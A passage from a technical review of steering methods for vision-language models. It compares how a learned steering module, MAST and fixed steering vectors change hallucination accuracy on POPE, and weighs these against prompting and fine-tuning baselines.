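Hallucinations can be checked against the image, whereas describing a scene in a certain mood has no right answer. Jiang and colleagues used text directions to remove hallucinated objects from descriptions. The learned module and MAST have both been tested on POPE, which consists of questions about whether a particular object is in a photograph. Its hardest set, called adversarial, includes questions about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph.

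Siyakumar and colleagues gave the module hand-written pairs, such as "describes only visible elements" and "describes elements not present", instead of training it on hallucination data. Accuracy over all three sets of questions rose from 84.5% to 86.4%. For MAST, Chen and colleagues built a new bank from 1,200 POPE training questions and tested on different photographs. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points on the three sets.

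The published scores also show what kind of answer changed. If half the questions are about objects that are present, accuracy $a$ and the F1 score $F$ together give the share of present objects that the model confirms:

$$\text{share confirmed} = \frac{F(1-a)}{1-F}.$$

On the adversarial questions, this gives approximately the following percentages without and with steering.

| Method | Accuracy | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects wrongly confirmed |
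|---|---|---|---|
| SteerVLM | 79.8 → 81.5 | 90 → 87 | 31 → 24 |
| MAST | 78.5 → 79.1 | 89 → 89 | 32 → 30 |

SteerVLM prevents more hallucinations, but it also makes the model answer "no" about some objects that are in the image. Part of its gain may therefore come from a general shift toward answering "no". Comparing it with a baseline that only lowers the score of "yes" by a constant, chosen on separate questions, would show how much of the gain comes from that shift.

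Fixed vectors did not reliably help, and the damage varied between tests. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored about 84% without steering in both Siyakumar and colleagues' test and Chen and colleagues' test. Adding an average difference to the model lowered its score to 56.2% in the first test and to an average of 83.0% in the second. Judging by the scores in the first test, the steered model said "yes" to nearly everything, so the vector may have been too strong. A new method's lead over fixed vectors is weak evidence that it is better unless the researchers have tuned those vectors properly.

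### Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines

When the user can state the desired behaviour in words, the obvious alternative is to put it in the prompt. Siyakumar and colleagues compared the module with prompting for attitudes, on 384 samples. The module scored 0.78, prompting alone 0.57, and prompting with one example 0.35. Their hallucination results have no prompting baseline, although a user could easily write the instruction "describe only visible elements".

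Chen and colleagues compared MAST only with other steering methods, but their control experiment also tested a prompt that told the unsteered model to ground its answer carefully in the image. Average accuracy on the validation questions was 47.3% with this instruction and about 51% without it. The instruction did not produce MAST's gains, though a single prompt is a weak test of prompting.

Fine-tuning is the fairer comparison for a method that learns from labelled examples of the task. MAST uses 512 labelled examples for CV-Bench, which is enough to train a few extra weights or a classifier on the last token. SteerVLM trains its module for five epochs, so the natural comparison is with an equally small set of weights trained on the same responses. Neither study reports these baselines.

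Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on synthetic scenes, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra loss that rewarded correct spatial IDs at layer 11. After 3,200 steps, accuracy on real photographs from COCO-Spatial rose from 77% to 85% with ordinary training and to 91% with the extra loss. The researchers also report that both versions peak at around 90% before they overfit, so the extra loss may mainly make the model learn faster. Unlike steering, this training requires the true locations only for the synthetic scenes, and the fine-tuned model answers new questions without any edit to its activations.
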